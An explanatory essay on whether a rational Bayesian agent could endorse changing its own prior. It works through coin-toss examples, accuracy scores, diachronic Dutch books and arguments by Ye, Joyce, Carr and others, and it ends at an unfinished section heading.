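# Should a rational agent endorse changing its own prior beliefs?

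## What is a prior, and what would count as changing it?

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. An agent's credence in a claim is how strongly it believes the claim, written as a probability between 0 (certainty that the claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Most Bayesians accept two rules. First, an agent's credences should obey the laws of probability, so that its credences in a claim and in the claim's negation add up to 1. Second, when the agent learns something, it should update by conditioning, which means that its new credence in X should equal its old credence in X given what it has just learned. A prior is the set of credences this process starts from. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent could ever have good reason to replace its own prior, partly because they use the word "prior" in more than one way.

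### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose Ann has a coin that is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time. She has no idea which, so her credence in each is 0.5. Before she tosses it, there are four possibilities: fair and heads (0.25), fair and tails (0.25), weighted and heads (0.4), and weighted and tails (0.1). She tosses it and it lands heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning as setting the probabilities of the possibilities that the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Here the two tails possibilities drop to zero and the two heads possibilities sum to 0.65, so Ann's credence that the coin is weighted rises to 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62.

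Bayes' rule is the same calculation as a formula. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here P(H) is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (0.8 for a head from the weighted coin), and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence (0.65).

Ben and Cara watch the same tosses. Ben thinks weighted coins are rare and starts with a credence of 0.1 that this coin is weighted. Cara starts out certain that the coin is fair.

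| Evidence so far | Ann's credence in "weighted" | Ben's | Cara's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| One toss, heads | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 tosses, 8 heads | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 50 tosses, 40 heads | 0.9999 | 0.9994 | 0 |

After ten tosses, Ann thinks the coin is probably weighted and Ben thinks it is probably fair, though neither has made a mistake. After fifty, they almost agree. For both of them, each head multiplies the odds on "weighted" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Ann's odds are always nine times Ben's, but once both odds are in the thousands, Ann and Ben are both almost certain that the coin is weighted. Cara's odds began at zero, so they stay at zero however many heads come up.

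General theorems of this kind show that two Bayesian agents will both be certain that their credences will merge as shared evidence accumulates, provided that their priors give probability zero to the same events, according to *Essays on Learning and Induction*. But the agents could be certain of this and wrong. The theorems also concern the long run, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard worry that the long run might be too long. An agent who began with a credence of one in a million that the coin is weighted would need about seventy tosses, four-fifths of them heads, just to reach even odds.

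Cara's case also shows how much a prior settles in advance. A prior gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, not only to the hypotheses one has named, which makes it, formally, "a giant look-up table", in the words of Tyrrell_McAllister (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Priors as Mathematical Objects*. In Ann's table "heads" has probability 0.65 and "heads, heads" has 0.445, so once she has seen one head her probability for another is 0.445/0.65, about 0.68. The table fixed how she would learn from the first toss before she tossed anything. In Cara's table every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability, 1 in 1,024, so after nine heads in a row she still gives heads on the tenth a probability of one half. Both tables obey the laws of probability, and so do some priors on which seeing a hundred black ravens makes it less likely that the next one will be black.

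The problem of the priors is an old dispute about which of these priors a rational agent may have. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be unbiased, which usually means spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. A smaller group judges a prior by the conclusions it would lead to, and *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends a version of this view whose basic requirement is that credences converge to the truth as evidence comes in. All three positions are about which prior to have. Whether an agent that already has a prior could want a different one is a separate question, and it arises even if the subjectivists are right.

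### Two meanings of "prior"

After ten tosses, Ann's credence that the coin is weighted is 0.87. If she is about to toss it again, a statistician might call 0.87 her prior, meaning her credence before the eleventh toss. Her prior could also mean the standard by which she has been reading the evidence all along, in which case it is still 0.5. The philosopher Ru Ye separates these two uses in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*. It makes no sense to speak of changing the credence Ann held just before a toss, because nothing she does later can alter what it was at that moment. But she can change her standard by starting to read the same evidence differently. From here on, "prior" means this standard, which some philosophers call an "ur-prior".

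To apply the standard, an agent should set its credence in any claim X to P(X | E), where P is its prior and E is all the evidence it now has. Meacham points out in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that this rule, unlike conditioning step by step, specifies how an agent can recover from a mistake. Suppose Ben miscalculates after the first head and moves to 0.30 instead of 0.15. If he conditions that mistaken credence on a second head, he gets 0.41, which still contains the error. If he goes back to his prior of 0.1 and conditions it on both heads, he gets the correct 0.22. In a sense, Ben has changed his mind without new evidence, but he has not changed his prior.

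Meacham also shows that philosophers use "ur-prior" in different senses. Some mean the credences the agent actually began with, which can't change because they are facts about the past. Others mean whatever function fits the agent's credences and evidence at every time. In that sense, an agent who switched evidential standards would have no ur-prior, since no one function would fit both before and after the switch. The third option is to identify the ur-prior with the agent's evidential standards, which are a feature of its present state of mind, perhaps what it finds plausible apart from any evidence or how it is disposed to respond to evidence. These standards can change over time, so this is the reading on which it makes sense to ask whether an agent should want to change its prior. It also fits artificial agents, whose standards may be something a programmer wrote down.

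### What people call changing a prior

Even with the meaning of the word settled, "she changed her prior" may describe three quite different events.

People often describe plain conditioning as changing a prior. They say Ann is "updating a prior" when her credence goes from 0.5 to 0.62 after she sees a head. But her prior already determined the exact size of that change, and the prior itself stays the same.

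"Changing a prior" may also describe an agent revising some uncertain quantity inside a larger prior. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The agent watches some demonstration tosses before it has to act. Such an agent at first gives heads a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.75 after eight heads in ten tosses. It has kept one prior throughout, a uniform distribution over the possible biases, and conditioned it on the tosses, though someone who saw only the two probabilities might think it had replaced a "fair coin" prior with a "weighted coin" prior. Much of what looks like open-mindedness about one's prior is conditioning of this kind, and a large enough prior can account for many apparent changes in this way.

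Ann replaces her prior if, having learned nothing, she changes her credence in "weighted" from 0.5 to 0.1. This also changes how she would respond to every possible run of tosses. Eight heads in ten would now bring her credence to 0.43 instead of 0.87. Replacement is prior modification in the strict sense, and it is the only kind of change that raises a puzzle. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a post about decision theory, names two things that might prompt it. An agent may become aware of possibilities that its prior did not include, or it may reflect on the principles for setting priors and change its mind about them.

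An outsider cannot always tell from the numbers alone whether Ann has changed her prior or conditioned on evidence. If her credence that the coin is weighted went from 0.5 to 0.1, a friend could have told her it was fair. Conditioning on that remark would produce the same shift if she thought the friend nine times more likely to say this about a fair coin than about a weighted one. A result that goes back to Diaconis and Zabell gives the exact conditions under which a change in credences can be represented as conditioning in some larger model. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) extends the result to an agent with several possible later credences, whose present credences must fit the later ones as a general "reflection principle" requires. If Ann can foresee that she will end up at 0.1 whatever happens, her change cannot be represented this way, because an agent cannot expect conditioning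 to move her credence in a direction she already knows. When a change can be represented as conditioning, whether it was conditioning depends on whether Ann actually learned something that her prior already determined how to respond to.

Statisticians have argued over a practical version of this question, which is whether a Bayesian may change a prior after seeing the results. The statistician Stephen Senn, in *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong* (2011), holds that no conceivable data should make a true Bayesian want to change their prior. If some possible result would, then the prior was wrong from the start, even for the results that would not have made them want to change it. Gelman (2013), in *Economists argue about Bayes*, disagrees and says that a Bayesian need not stick with a prior any more than a scientist need stick with a model. Both commented on a blog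 post by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*, where Gelman described a statistical model as a placeholder. He argued that if a model's conclusions make no sense, the analyst must have had information that they left out of the model, and should improve it and run it again.

Much of this dispute seems to be about whether the prior an analyst writes down is the one they actually hold. One of Mayo's commenters gives the case of an analyst who assumes that some average lies between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and then sees data that put it well above 100. If the analyst had never really ruled out 150, widening the range corrects a sloppy description of the prior but doesn't change the prior itself, in the sense that matters here. If the analyst had truly ruled out 150, widening the range replaces the prior, and Senn is right that nothing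 in the standard Bayesian account justifies that. Senn also has a fair complaint about analysts who keep a placeholder prior because the data look fine, but would have thrown it out had the data looked odd. They report their results too confidently because they treat the prior as though it had been beyond question.

### Endorsing a change

An agent endorses a modification when, by its current beliefs and aims, it expects the modification to have a higher value than leaving things as they are. Demski and colleagues use the same idea to define trust. On their definition, an agent trusts its later self, relative to a stated set of possible modifications, when it does not prefer to make any of those modifications to its later self, given the opportunity.

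A prior can change without the agent endorsing the change. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski describes a robot whose beliefs cosmic rays occasionally alter, so that the environment in effect gives it a new prior. Afterwards the robot may be content with the change, because it now judges everything by the new prior. But whether it endorses the change depends on how it would have judged it just before the ray struck, and it would presumably have rejected it. Demski adds that a designer could give the robot beliefs that allow for such accidents, so that it repairs itself when it finds evidence of a damaged memory cell. The robot can approve of this kind of repair in advance, by its original prior.

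The definition is deliberately broad, and it includes some uninteresting cases. If someone offers Ann a fortune to take a pill that will make her slightly too suspicious of coins, she may well endorse the change for the money, which isn't puzzling. It is harder to see how she could endorse a new prior because she expected it to be a better guide to the truth than her current one.

Ann can judge priors only by using her own. To call another prior more accurate, she must find that it does better on average across the possibilities, weighting each by the probability her own prior gives it. On the usual measures of accuracy, her own prior then scores better than any other. So it seems that a coherent agent, whether Ann or Cara, should never want a different prior, whichever one it started with.

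Yet we have at least three reasons to be uneasy with a prior that never changes. First, an agent may trust someone else's judgment more than its own. Ann, for example, may prefer the credences of someone who is better at judging coins, even without knowing what they are. Second, an agent may learn where its prior came from. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose prior contains an optimism setting, anywhere from -100 to +100, which affects its view of everything it does not yet know. The AI learns that a drunk programmer chose the setting by mashing the number pad. It has found no flaw in its reasoning, but it now knows that its outlook is an accident. Third, a prior may leave out the truth. Suppose Ann's coin is neither fair nor weighted but contains a mechanism that makes it alternate between heads and tails. After a hundred tosses, her credence that it is weighted will be below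 one in a billion. She will be almost certain that the coin is fair and will keep giving heads a probability of one half on each toss, even though the pattern would be obvious to anyone watching.

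## Why does a Bayesian agent seem bound to keep its prior?

Suppose an agent's credence in some claim X is 0.6, and it is considering changing it to 0.4 without having learned anything. The agent can only judge the change by its own probabilities, and by those it expects 0.6 to do better than 0.4 or any other number. Many of the arguments philosophers give for keeping one's prior are variations on this calculation.

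### The accuracy argument

Under squared-error loss, an agent with credence c in X loses (c − x)², where x is 1 if X is true and 0 if X is false. With a credence of 0.6, it loses 0.16 if X is true and 0.36 if X is false. Because it thinks X is 60% likely, it expects to lose 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if it keeps that credence and 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28 if it moves to 0.4. To the agent, then, moving looks like it would increase its expected loss by 0.04.

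The same thing happens for any pair of numbers. If the agent's credence is p and it considers holding q instead, its expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 \;=\; p-2pq+q^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$$

The term p(1 − p) is the loss the agent expects because it is unsure about X, and it does not depend on q. The term (p − q)² is the extra loss it expects from holding q instead of p. This extra loss is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so any change from p increases the expected loss, though a small change adds very little (moving from 0.6 to 0.59 adds 0.0001).

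A prior covers many claims. The Brier score, a standard measure for a whole set of credences, adds up their squared errors, so if an agent departs from its own credence in any one claim, the total it expects goes up, and changing its credence in another claim can't offset the increase. Ann, whose credence that her coin is weighted is 0.5, expects a loss of 0.25 from her own credence and 0.41 from Ben's credence of 0.1. Ben expects 0.09 from his and 0.25 from hers. Each thinks that adopting the other's credence would raise the expected loss by 0.16, because the increase is the squared difference between their credences, (p − q)², which is the same for both.

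The derivation assumes that q is a particular number the agent can name, which excludes alternatives picked out by a description, such as "whatever the best forecaster thinks". It also assumes that holding q affects only the score, and Ye builds a counterexample by dropping this second assumption.

### Why the score should be strictly proper

The result depends on the choice of score. The table shows what an agent that gives X a probability of 0.6 expects to lose under three scores if it keeps that probability, moves to 0.4, or becomes certain of X.

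| Score | Stay at 0.6 | Move to 0.4 | Move to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic (minus the log of the credence given to the truth) | 0.67 | 0.75 | infinite |
| Absolute error (plain distance from the truth) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Under absolute error, the agent would expect to score best by becoming certain of X, even though it thinks there is a 40% chance that X is false. Squared error and the logarithmic score avoid this problem because they are strictly proper, which means that an agent with coherent credences always expects those credences to score better than any other fixed ones. The accuracy argument works for every strictly proper score but fails for absolute error.

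Joyce's argument for strict propriety in *Accuracy and Coherence* starts with modest credences. A credence is modest if its holder expects some other credence to score better. Someone with modest credences is in an odd position, because she relies on them for all her estimates, including the estimate that she should not rely on them. Joyce compares this to believing "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". If modesty is a defect, a good score should not make a credence modest when that credence is clearly the right one to have.

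Joyce then argues that any coherent credence could be the right one. An agent might know that the objective chance of X is 0.6 and nothing else that bears on X. It should then have a credence of 0.6 in X. A score that pushed it towards certainty would rule out a credence that the evidence requires. Since the same could happen for any coherent set of credences, the score must not rule out any of them, which means it must be strictly proper.

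Joyce discusses Patrick Maher, who defended absolute error as the natural way to measure distance from the truth and argued that teachers use it whenever they average grades. Joyce replies with the example of a fair die. Whichever face comes up, someone who gives each face a credence of 1/6 has an average absolute error of 10/36, while someone who is certain of each face that it will not come up has an average of 6/36. Absolute error thus favours a set of beliefs that cannot all be true over the sensible one. That seems a good reason to reject it, though the argument for strict propriety as a whole remains in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) records a criticism by Alan Hájek and a defence by Richard Pettigrew.

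Using strict propriety to defend a fixed prior is also somewhat circular. Joyce selects scores on the ground that a reasonable agent should not expect to do better with other credences, and under those scores no coherent agent does. The argument still has some force, because the example of the known chance is hard to deny. But strict propriety treats an agent that knows the chance, and so has excellent grounds for its 0.6, the same as an agent that merely started out at 0.6 and may have no grounds for it. Joyce also says that scores are for assessing beliefs, which people do not generally choose, and that even a modest agent would have only a provisional reason to change its mind.

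### Letting a successor place the bet

A practical version of the argument needs no theory of accuracy. Suppose the agent, whose credence in X is 0.6, can either decide whether to take a bet or leave that decision to a successor whose credence in X is 0.4. The bet costs 0.5 and pays 1 if X is true. The agent values it at 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and would take it. The successor would value it at −0.1 and turn it down. Handing over the decision therefore costs the agent 0.1 in expectation, so it would rather decide for itself or have a successor that shares its credence.

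At most other prices the agent would lose nothing. Both would take the bet at 0.3, and both would refuse it at 0.7. They disagree only when the price t lies between their two credences, and the agent then forgoes p − t. If the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected cost of leaving the decision to a successor with a lower credence q is

$$\int_q^p (p-t)\,dt \;=\; \tfrac12\,(p-q)^2$$

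For 0.6 and 0.4 this comes to 0.02, half the squared-error penalty. The formula is the same if the successor's credence is higher. So squared error is proportional to the money an agent expects to lose if its successor uses the wrong credence for a wide range of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this idea by Ben Levinstein, which builds on a theorem of Mark Schervish. Levinstein scores credences by the practical value of the decisions they lead to and arrives at the strictly proper scores.

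This partly answers the charge of circularity, because the bets determine the shape of the penalty and nobody has to assume that modesty is a defect. But the agent still uses its own 0.6 to value the bets. The successor would likewise refuse to let the agent handle its bets, because it would value them using its own probability.

### Planning for evidence

A prior also fixes how an agent will respond to evidence it has not yet seen, so a full case for keeping it has to cover those responses. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a proof by Peter Brown that extends the betting argument to cover them. For each thing the agent might learn, the act that looks best after conditioning has at least as high an expected value in that case, by the agent's present credences, as the act any other rule would select. When the cases are weighted by their present probabilities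 and summed, conditioning therefore does at least as well overall, and strictly better if the other rule ever leads to an act that looks worse after conditioning.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove the corresponding result for accuracy. A plan assigns a set of credences to each piece of evidence the agent might receive, and they show that the plan to condition has the highest expected accuracy. With a strictly proper score, no other plan does as well. The reason is similar to the one for a single credence. Ann now assesses the case where she learns that the coin landed heads using her present probabilities given heads. By those probabilities, the credences with the highest expected accuracy are the probabilities themselves.

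Before Ann tosses her coin, she can compare three ways of handling the result.

| Ann's plan | Credence in "weighted" after heads | After tails | Expected squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Condition her own prior | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.225 |
| Switch to Ben's prior and condition that | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.386 |

The agent expects to become slightly more accurate if she looks at the coin and updates from her own prior. If she updates from Ben's prior instead, she expects to end up less accurate than if she had never looked.

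As Schoenfield (2017) points out in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Greaves and Wallace's theorem assumes that the things an agent might learn divide up the possibilities without overlap, and that the agent is certain that whatever it learns will be true. Either assumption can fail. Suppose a friend watches two coin tosses and will tell Ann either that the first landed heads or that both did. These reports overlap, since the first toss landed heads in both cases. If the friend would have mentioned a second head, then hearing only about the first is a sign that the second landed tails, and Ann would lose accuracy by ignoring that. Schoenfield proves that the best plan in general is to condition on the fact that one learned a given thing, which may be more informative than the thing itself. This result changes what Ann should condition on but gives her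 no reason to use a different prior.

A more serious limit is that the theorem is about plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original accuracy arguments tell an agent how to plan to respond to evidence it does not yet have. Suppose Ann plans to condition but, after seeing heads, finds herself interpreting the toss using Ben's prior. Her earlier self would object, but her present self, calculating with the new prior, would not. To criticise her present credences, we need a principle that binds her to her earlier plan, and accuracy as she now estimates it does not provide one.

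The theorem also shows only that Ann should *expect* to do worse by departing from the plan, and departing may still turn out well. *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* contrasts this with the usual accuracy argument for obeying the laws of probability, on which incoherent credences do worse than some coherent alternative no matter what is true. According to *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019), there is an equally strong argument for conditioning, which assesses an agent's credences before and after the evidence as a pair.

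An agent might move its credence in X from 0.6 today to 0.4 tomorrow, with no evidence in between. Its squared errors for the two days add up to 0.52 whether X is true (0.16 + 0.36) or false (0.36 + 0.16). An agent that stays at 0.5 on both days has a total of 0.50 in either case, so it is certain to do better. This faults the combination of 0.6 followed by 0.4, but it doesn't show that the agent should keep 0.6. If X is false, staying at 0.6 gives a total of 0.72, which is worse than switching.

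### A guaranteed loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair one at a time but that together guarantee it a loss. A diachronic Dutch book spreads the bets over time. If the agent's probability for X will go from 0.6 to 0.4 overnight, a bookmaker can sell the agent a bet on X for 0.6 today and buy it back for 0.4 tomorrow. The agent loses 0.2 whether or not X is true.

David Lewis found a way to do the same to an agent whose change of mind depends on what it learns. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973, and Lewis's own version appeared in 1999. Suppose Ann plans to keep her prior if the coin lands tails but replace it with a more sceptical one if it lands heads, which would put her at 0.5 instead of 8/13 (about 0.62). The bookmaker then proceeds as follows.

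1. Before the toss, he sells Ann a bet that pays $130 if the coin is weighted, with a full refund if the toss lands tails. Her credence in "weighted" given heads is 8/13, so she considers $80 a fair price.
2. He also sells her a bet that pays $15 if the toss lands heads. Her credence in heads is 0.65, so she considers $9.75 fair.
3. If the toss lands heads, he offers to buy back the $130 bet. Her credence is now 0.5, so she accepts $65.

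If the coin lands heads, Ann loses $15 on the first bet and wins $15 on the second, so she is down the $9.75 she paid for the second. If it lands tails, she gets her $80 back and is again down $9.75. The bookmaker needed to know her plan, but nothing about the coin that she didn't know.

The argument assumes that Ann will accept any bet she considers fair, no matter how many she is offered. If she can foresee the whole sequence, she might decline the first bet. The argument also assumes that she has a plan the bookmaker can exploit. If she changes her prior on reflection, in a way that neither of them foresaw, he would not have known which bets to offer. So the diachronic Dutch book is an argument against a policy of changing one's prior in a foreseeable way, and a much weaker argument against a change that nobody could predict.

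A further difficulty, raised by the philosopher David Christensen, is that a bookmaker can exploit two people who disagree in the same way. If he sold a bet on the weighted coin to Ann for 0.5 and bought one from Ben for 0.1, the two of them would be certain to lose 0.4 between them. Nobody takes this to show that either is irrational, or that they ought to agree. To conclude from a guaranteed loss that Ann is irrational when she disagrees with her earlier self, we have to assume that she must agree with her earlier self even though she doesn't have to agree with Ben. An agent building a successor might well want the successor to share its prior, since the agent will bear the losses, but that is a practical reason for keeping the prior and not evidence that the prior is right.

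### Conservatism, stable plans and uniqueness

Ye lists some other arguments for keeping a prior. The most direct is that changing a prior breaks the rule of conditioning. An agent that has learned nothing has only a tautology to condition on, and conditioning on a tautology leaves every credence unchanged. Ye replies that this argument works for some formulations of the rule but not others. If the rule requires only that an agent's prior, evidence and credences be consistent with one another, then an agent that replaces its prior and recalculates all its credences has not broken it.

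Conservatives about belief, such as Gilbert Harman, hold that we should not give up a belief without a specific reason to doubt it. Christensen has questioned whether the mere fact that one believes something counts in its favour. Even if it does, conservatism would support keeping a prior only until the agent had a specific reason to doubt it, and the AI with the drunk programmer seems to have such a reason.

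Michael Titelbaum offers a practical argument. People make long-term plans that rely on their future selves assessing things roughly as they do now, and someone who kept changing her prior would keep abandoning projects halfway through. Ye replies that this makes changing priors inconvenient, but not epistemically irrational. The argument also doesn't cover the many claims that none of our plans depend on. Ye's reply is weaker for an agent that mainly wants to get things done, because such an agent may not care whether its reason for keeping its prior is practical or epistemic.

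Brian Hedden appeals to uniqueness, the view that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. If so, a rational agent's prior already gives the right response to every body of evidence, and changing it could only lead to credences that the evidence does not support. Ye leaves this argument aside and refers readers to a response by Titelbaum. Permissivists would resist the argument by denying uniqueness. They would say that Ann and Ben, who respond differently to eight heads in ten tosses, may both be reasonable. But even if uniqueness were true, Hedden's argument would support keeping only the correct prior, and an agent with any other prior ought to change it. An agent that can't tell whether its prior is correct can't use the argument to settle whether to change.

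### What an agent expects evidence to do to other people

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) shows that a Bayesian who won't adopt someone else's prior should still expect evidence to move the other person's credence toward their own, on average. Ann can't expect a toss to move her own credence in a particular direction, but she can expect it to raise Ben's. His credence that the coin is weighted will go from 0.10 to 0.151 after heads or to 0.043 after tails. Ben thinks heads has a probability of 0.53, so he expects his credence to average 0.10, where it started. Ann thinks heads has a probability of 0.65, so she expects his credence to average 0.113.

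More evidence strengthens the effect. With ten tosses to come, Ann expects Ben's credence to average about 0.26. If the tosses continued until they settled the question, she would expect it to average 0.5, her own starting credence. Ben, in turn, expects a single toss to lower Ann's credence from 0.50 to about 0.46 on average.

With only two hypotheses, Kartik and colleagues need no special conditions. With more than two, they need an ordering in which one person's prior, relative to the other's, increasingly favours higher hypotheses, and in which higher signals also favour higher hypotheses. It also follows that both people expect the gap between them to shrink on average, though a particular result may widen it. For example, Ann and Ben start 0.40 apart, and one head would leave them 0.46 apart.

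Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether people have these expectations. They recruited about 600 Americans on Prolific and asked them how likely a factual statement was to be true. There were twelve statements, for example that rhino horn is made of the same protein as human hair. In the treatment that tested the theorem, about 200 participants then learned what probability a group of earlier participants had given the same statement, and that each member of the group had then received a hint that was correct either 65% or 90% of the time. Without seeing the hints, they predicted the group's average answer after the hints, with a chance of a $10 bonus for accuracy.

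When a participant and the group had started within 5 percentage points of each other, the mean predicted shift was indistinguishable from zero for the weaker hints and about 5 points for the stronger ones. When they had started further apart, participants expected the group to end up closer to their own view, by about 12 points with the weaker hints and 17 with the stronger. Under Kartik and colleagues' theorem, better evidence should bring people closer, but the difference between the stronger and weaker hints was much smaller than a Bayesian would expect and only borderline significant in one of the tests. It came mainly from pairs who had started more than 40 points apart, and it disappeared for politically charged statements.

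Agranov and Detkova attribute the weak response mostly to people underestimating how far others will move. In a separate treatment, participants saw the hint that another person had received and predicted that person's new answer. For every 10-point difference between a Bayesian's answers in two cases, people's actual answers differed by about 6 points and the predictions by about 4.

The experiment's results also differed from the theorem in ways that bear on whether priors are fixed. The theorem treats Ann's prior as settled, so she learns nothing about the coin from hearing what Ben thinks. Participants' predictions fitted their own priors better than the group's, but Agranov and Detkova favour the explanation that people used a mix of the two, as though the group's opinion had made them less sure of their own. Participants who reported complete certainty also differed from Cara, who stays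 certain that her coin is fair however many heads come up. After a hint that contradicted them, their average credence in the answer they had been certain of fell from 100% to 63%. Perhaps they had rounded up a credence that was slightly below 100%. If they really were certain, conditioning cannot explain the drop.

None of this gives Ann a reason to think her prior is good. She and Ben each expect the evidence to support their own view, and at most one of them can be right about how the tosses will turn out.

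### Bad priors pass the same test

Under Dan's prior, the future tends to be unlike the past. Each time the coin lands heads, he becomes less confident that it will land heads again. After one head, his credence in another is 0.3, while Ann's is 0.68. Dan expects a squared-error loss of 0.21 from his own credence and 0.36 from Ann's. Ann expects 0.22 from her own and 0.36 from Dan's. If Dan could build a successor to handle his bets, he would give it his prior, and he would think a successor with Ann's prior was wasting money.

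Pointing to Dan's record may not help either. Suppose he has bet against heads for a hundred tosses and lost eighty times. Ann concludes that his method is bad. But if Dan reasons about methods as he reasons about coins, he will take a long run of failures as a reason to expect success. His prior obeys the laws of probability, he conditions on everything he sees, and his plans don't expose him to a Dutch book. Conservatism and the value of stable plans would also give him reason to carry on. Of the arguments above, only Hedden's could count against him, because it relies on a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the agent's own prior.

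In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor makes the general point with irrational Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese and that goblins control all puppies. Ira is perfectly coherent, and like Cara he will stay certain however much evidence he conditions on. Beddor observes that Dutch books and expected-accuracy arguments show only how an agent can best pursue its goals from its own point of view, so its credences could still be highly unreliable.

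Self-approval can still be a useful test when some candidates fail it. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, applies it to decision theories, the rules for choosing between actions. He shows that many rivals to expected utility theory would not recommend themselves to someone who used them to pick a decision theory, and he counts this against them. But with a strictly proper score, every coherent prior passes, including Dan's and Ira's. Ann would have approved of whichever coherent prior she started with, so her approval is no evidence that her prior is good.

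## Can changing a prior ever pay by the agent's own lights?

Ye accepts most of the accuracy argument, including strictly proper scores and the rule of maximising expected accuracy, but not its assumption that holding a credence affects only the agent's score. An agent with a different prior might come across evidence that it would otherwise have missed, so it could expect changing its prior to make it less accurate today but more accurate overall.

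### Trading accuracy now for accuracy later

Ye starts with someone ordering lunch. She knows the chicken salad will give her a utility of 1. She has never tried the duck-egg soup, and thinks it equally likely that she will love it (5) or hate it (−5). If she cares only about today's lunch, she should have the salad, because the soup has an expected utility of 0. But she will be back next week to choose between the same two dishes. Having the salad both times gives her a total of 2. If she tries the soup today, she will either love it and have it again, for a total of 10, or hate it and return to the salad, for a total of −4. Her expected total is therefore 3.

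In the version for beliefs, there are two possible worlds, and the agent's prior gives each a probability of 1/2. God will tell the agent which world is actual, but only if it first changes its prior to (1/3, 2/3). Ye scores the agent's credences once before God would speak and once after, then adds the two scores. If the agent makes the change, it expects a first score of

$$-\tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac13-1\right)^2+\left(\tfrac23\right)^2\right]-\tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(\tfrac23-1\right)^2\right]=-\tfrac49-\tfrac19=-\tfrac59$$

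Its second score will be 0, which is perfect, because by then it will know the truth.

| | First score | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at (1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Change to (1/3, 2/3) | −5/9 | 0 | −5/9 |

Ye's scores are negative, so higher is better, and they add up the errors for both worlds. Squared-error loss on a single proposition is positive and half as large, so the totals are 0.50 for staying and about 0.28 for changing. On that scale, moving to a credence the agent considers wrong adds (1/2 − 1/3)², or about 0.03, to its loss, and learning the truth reduces it by 0.25.

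With such a large saving, the change could be worthwhile even if God did not promise an answer. The chance of an answer would have to be above 1/9 if the agent could return to its old prior whenever God stayed silent, and above 1/5 if it had to keep the new one.

God's answer also settles the question completely, so it doesn't matter which prior the agent uses to interpret it. Ordinary evidence is less helpful. Suppose Ann can see more tosses of her coin only if she adopts Ben's prior and interprets them with it. If she keeps her own prior and sees nothing, she expects to lose 0.25 now and 0.25 later. If she switches and sees ten tosses, she expects to lose 0.41 now and 0.19 later, which is worse overall. She would need about twenty tosses to break even.

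The result also depends on how much of the future Ann counts. If she adds up her losses over three later days instead of one, ten tosses are just enough to make the switch worthwhile. Ye allows for any number of later times, with suitable discounting if there are infinitely many, but caring about accuracy doesn't settle how many an agent should include. Marxen argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* that the future causes problems for accuracy-based epistemology more generally.

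### Holding a credence can change its accuracy

The total that Ye's agent maximises is not strictly proper, since an agent with credences (1/2, 1/2) expects a higher total from (1/3, 2/3). Ye says this doesn't conflict with the case for strictly proper scores, which treats a set of credences as a mathematical object, regardless of who holds it, and doesn't cover what happens to a particular agent as a result of holding them.

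Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* gives a case where the usual formula for expected loss differs sharply from the loss you would expect to have after changing your credence. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you'll manage it. Suppose that conditioning on this leaves your credence at 0.5. By the usual formula, moving to 1 would raise your expected squared-error loss from 0.25 to 0.50. Yet you know that if you were certain of success, you would succeed and your loss would be 0. The formula gives 0.50 because it uses your current 0.5 probability of failure, even though you would never fail with a credence of 1.

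Carr concludes that what philosophers call "expected accuracy" is not the accuracy you should expect from adopting a credence. They could calculate that instead and still say that rational belief aims at accuracy, but they would have to give up conditioning in cases like the handstand. If they keep the usual formula, they keep conditioning but lose their explanation of why anyone should follow it. Carr prefers to keep the formula and look for another justification, because a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable here. The teacher's information favours neither success nor failure, and you might have good evidence that you tend to stay uncertain in such situations. It would also be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

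The accuracy argument for keeping a prior is weaker when holding a credence has effects, because an agent can then know that it would be closer to the truth with a different one. If it should keep its present credence anyway, the reason can't be that keeping it will make the agent more accurate.

### Would this happen without God?

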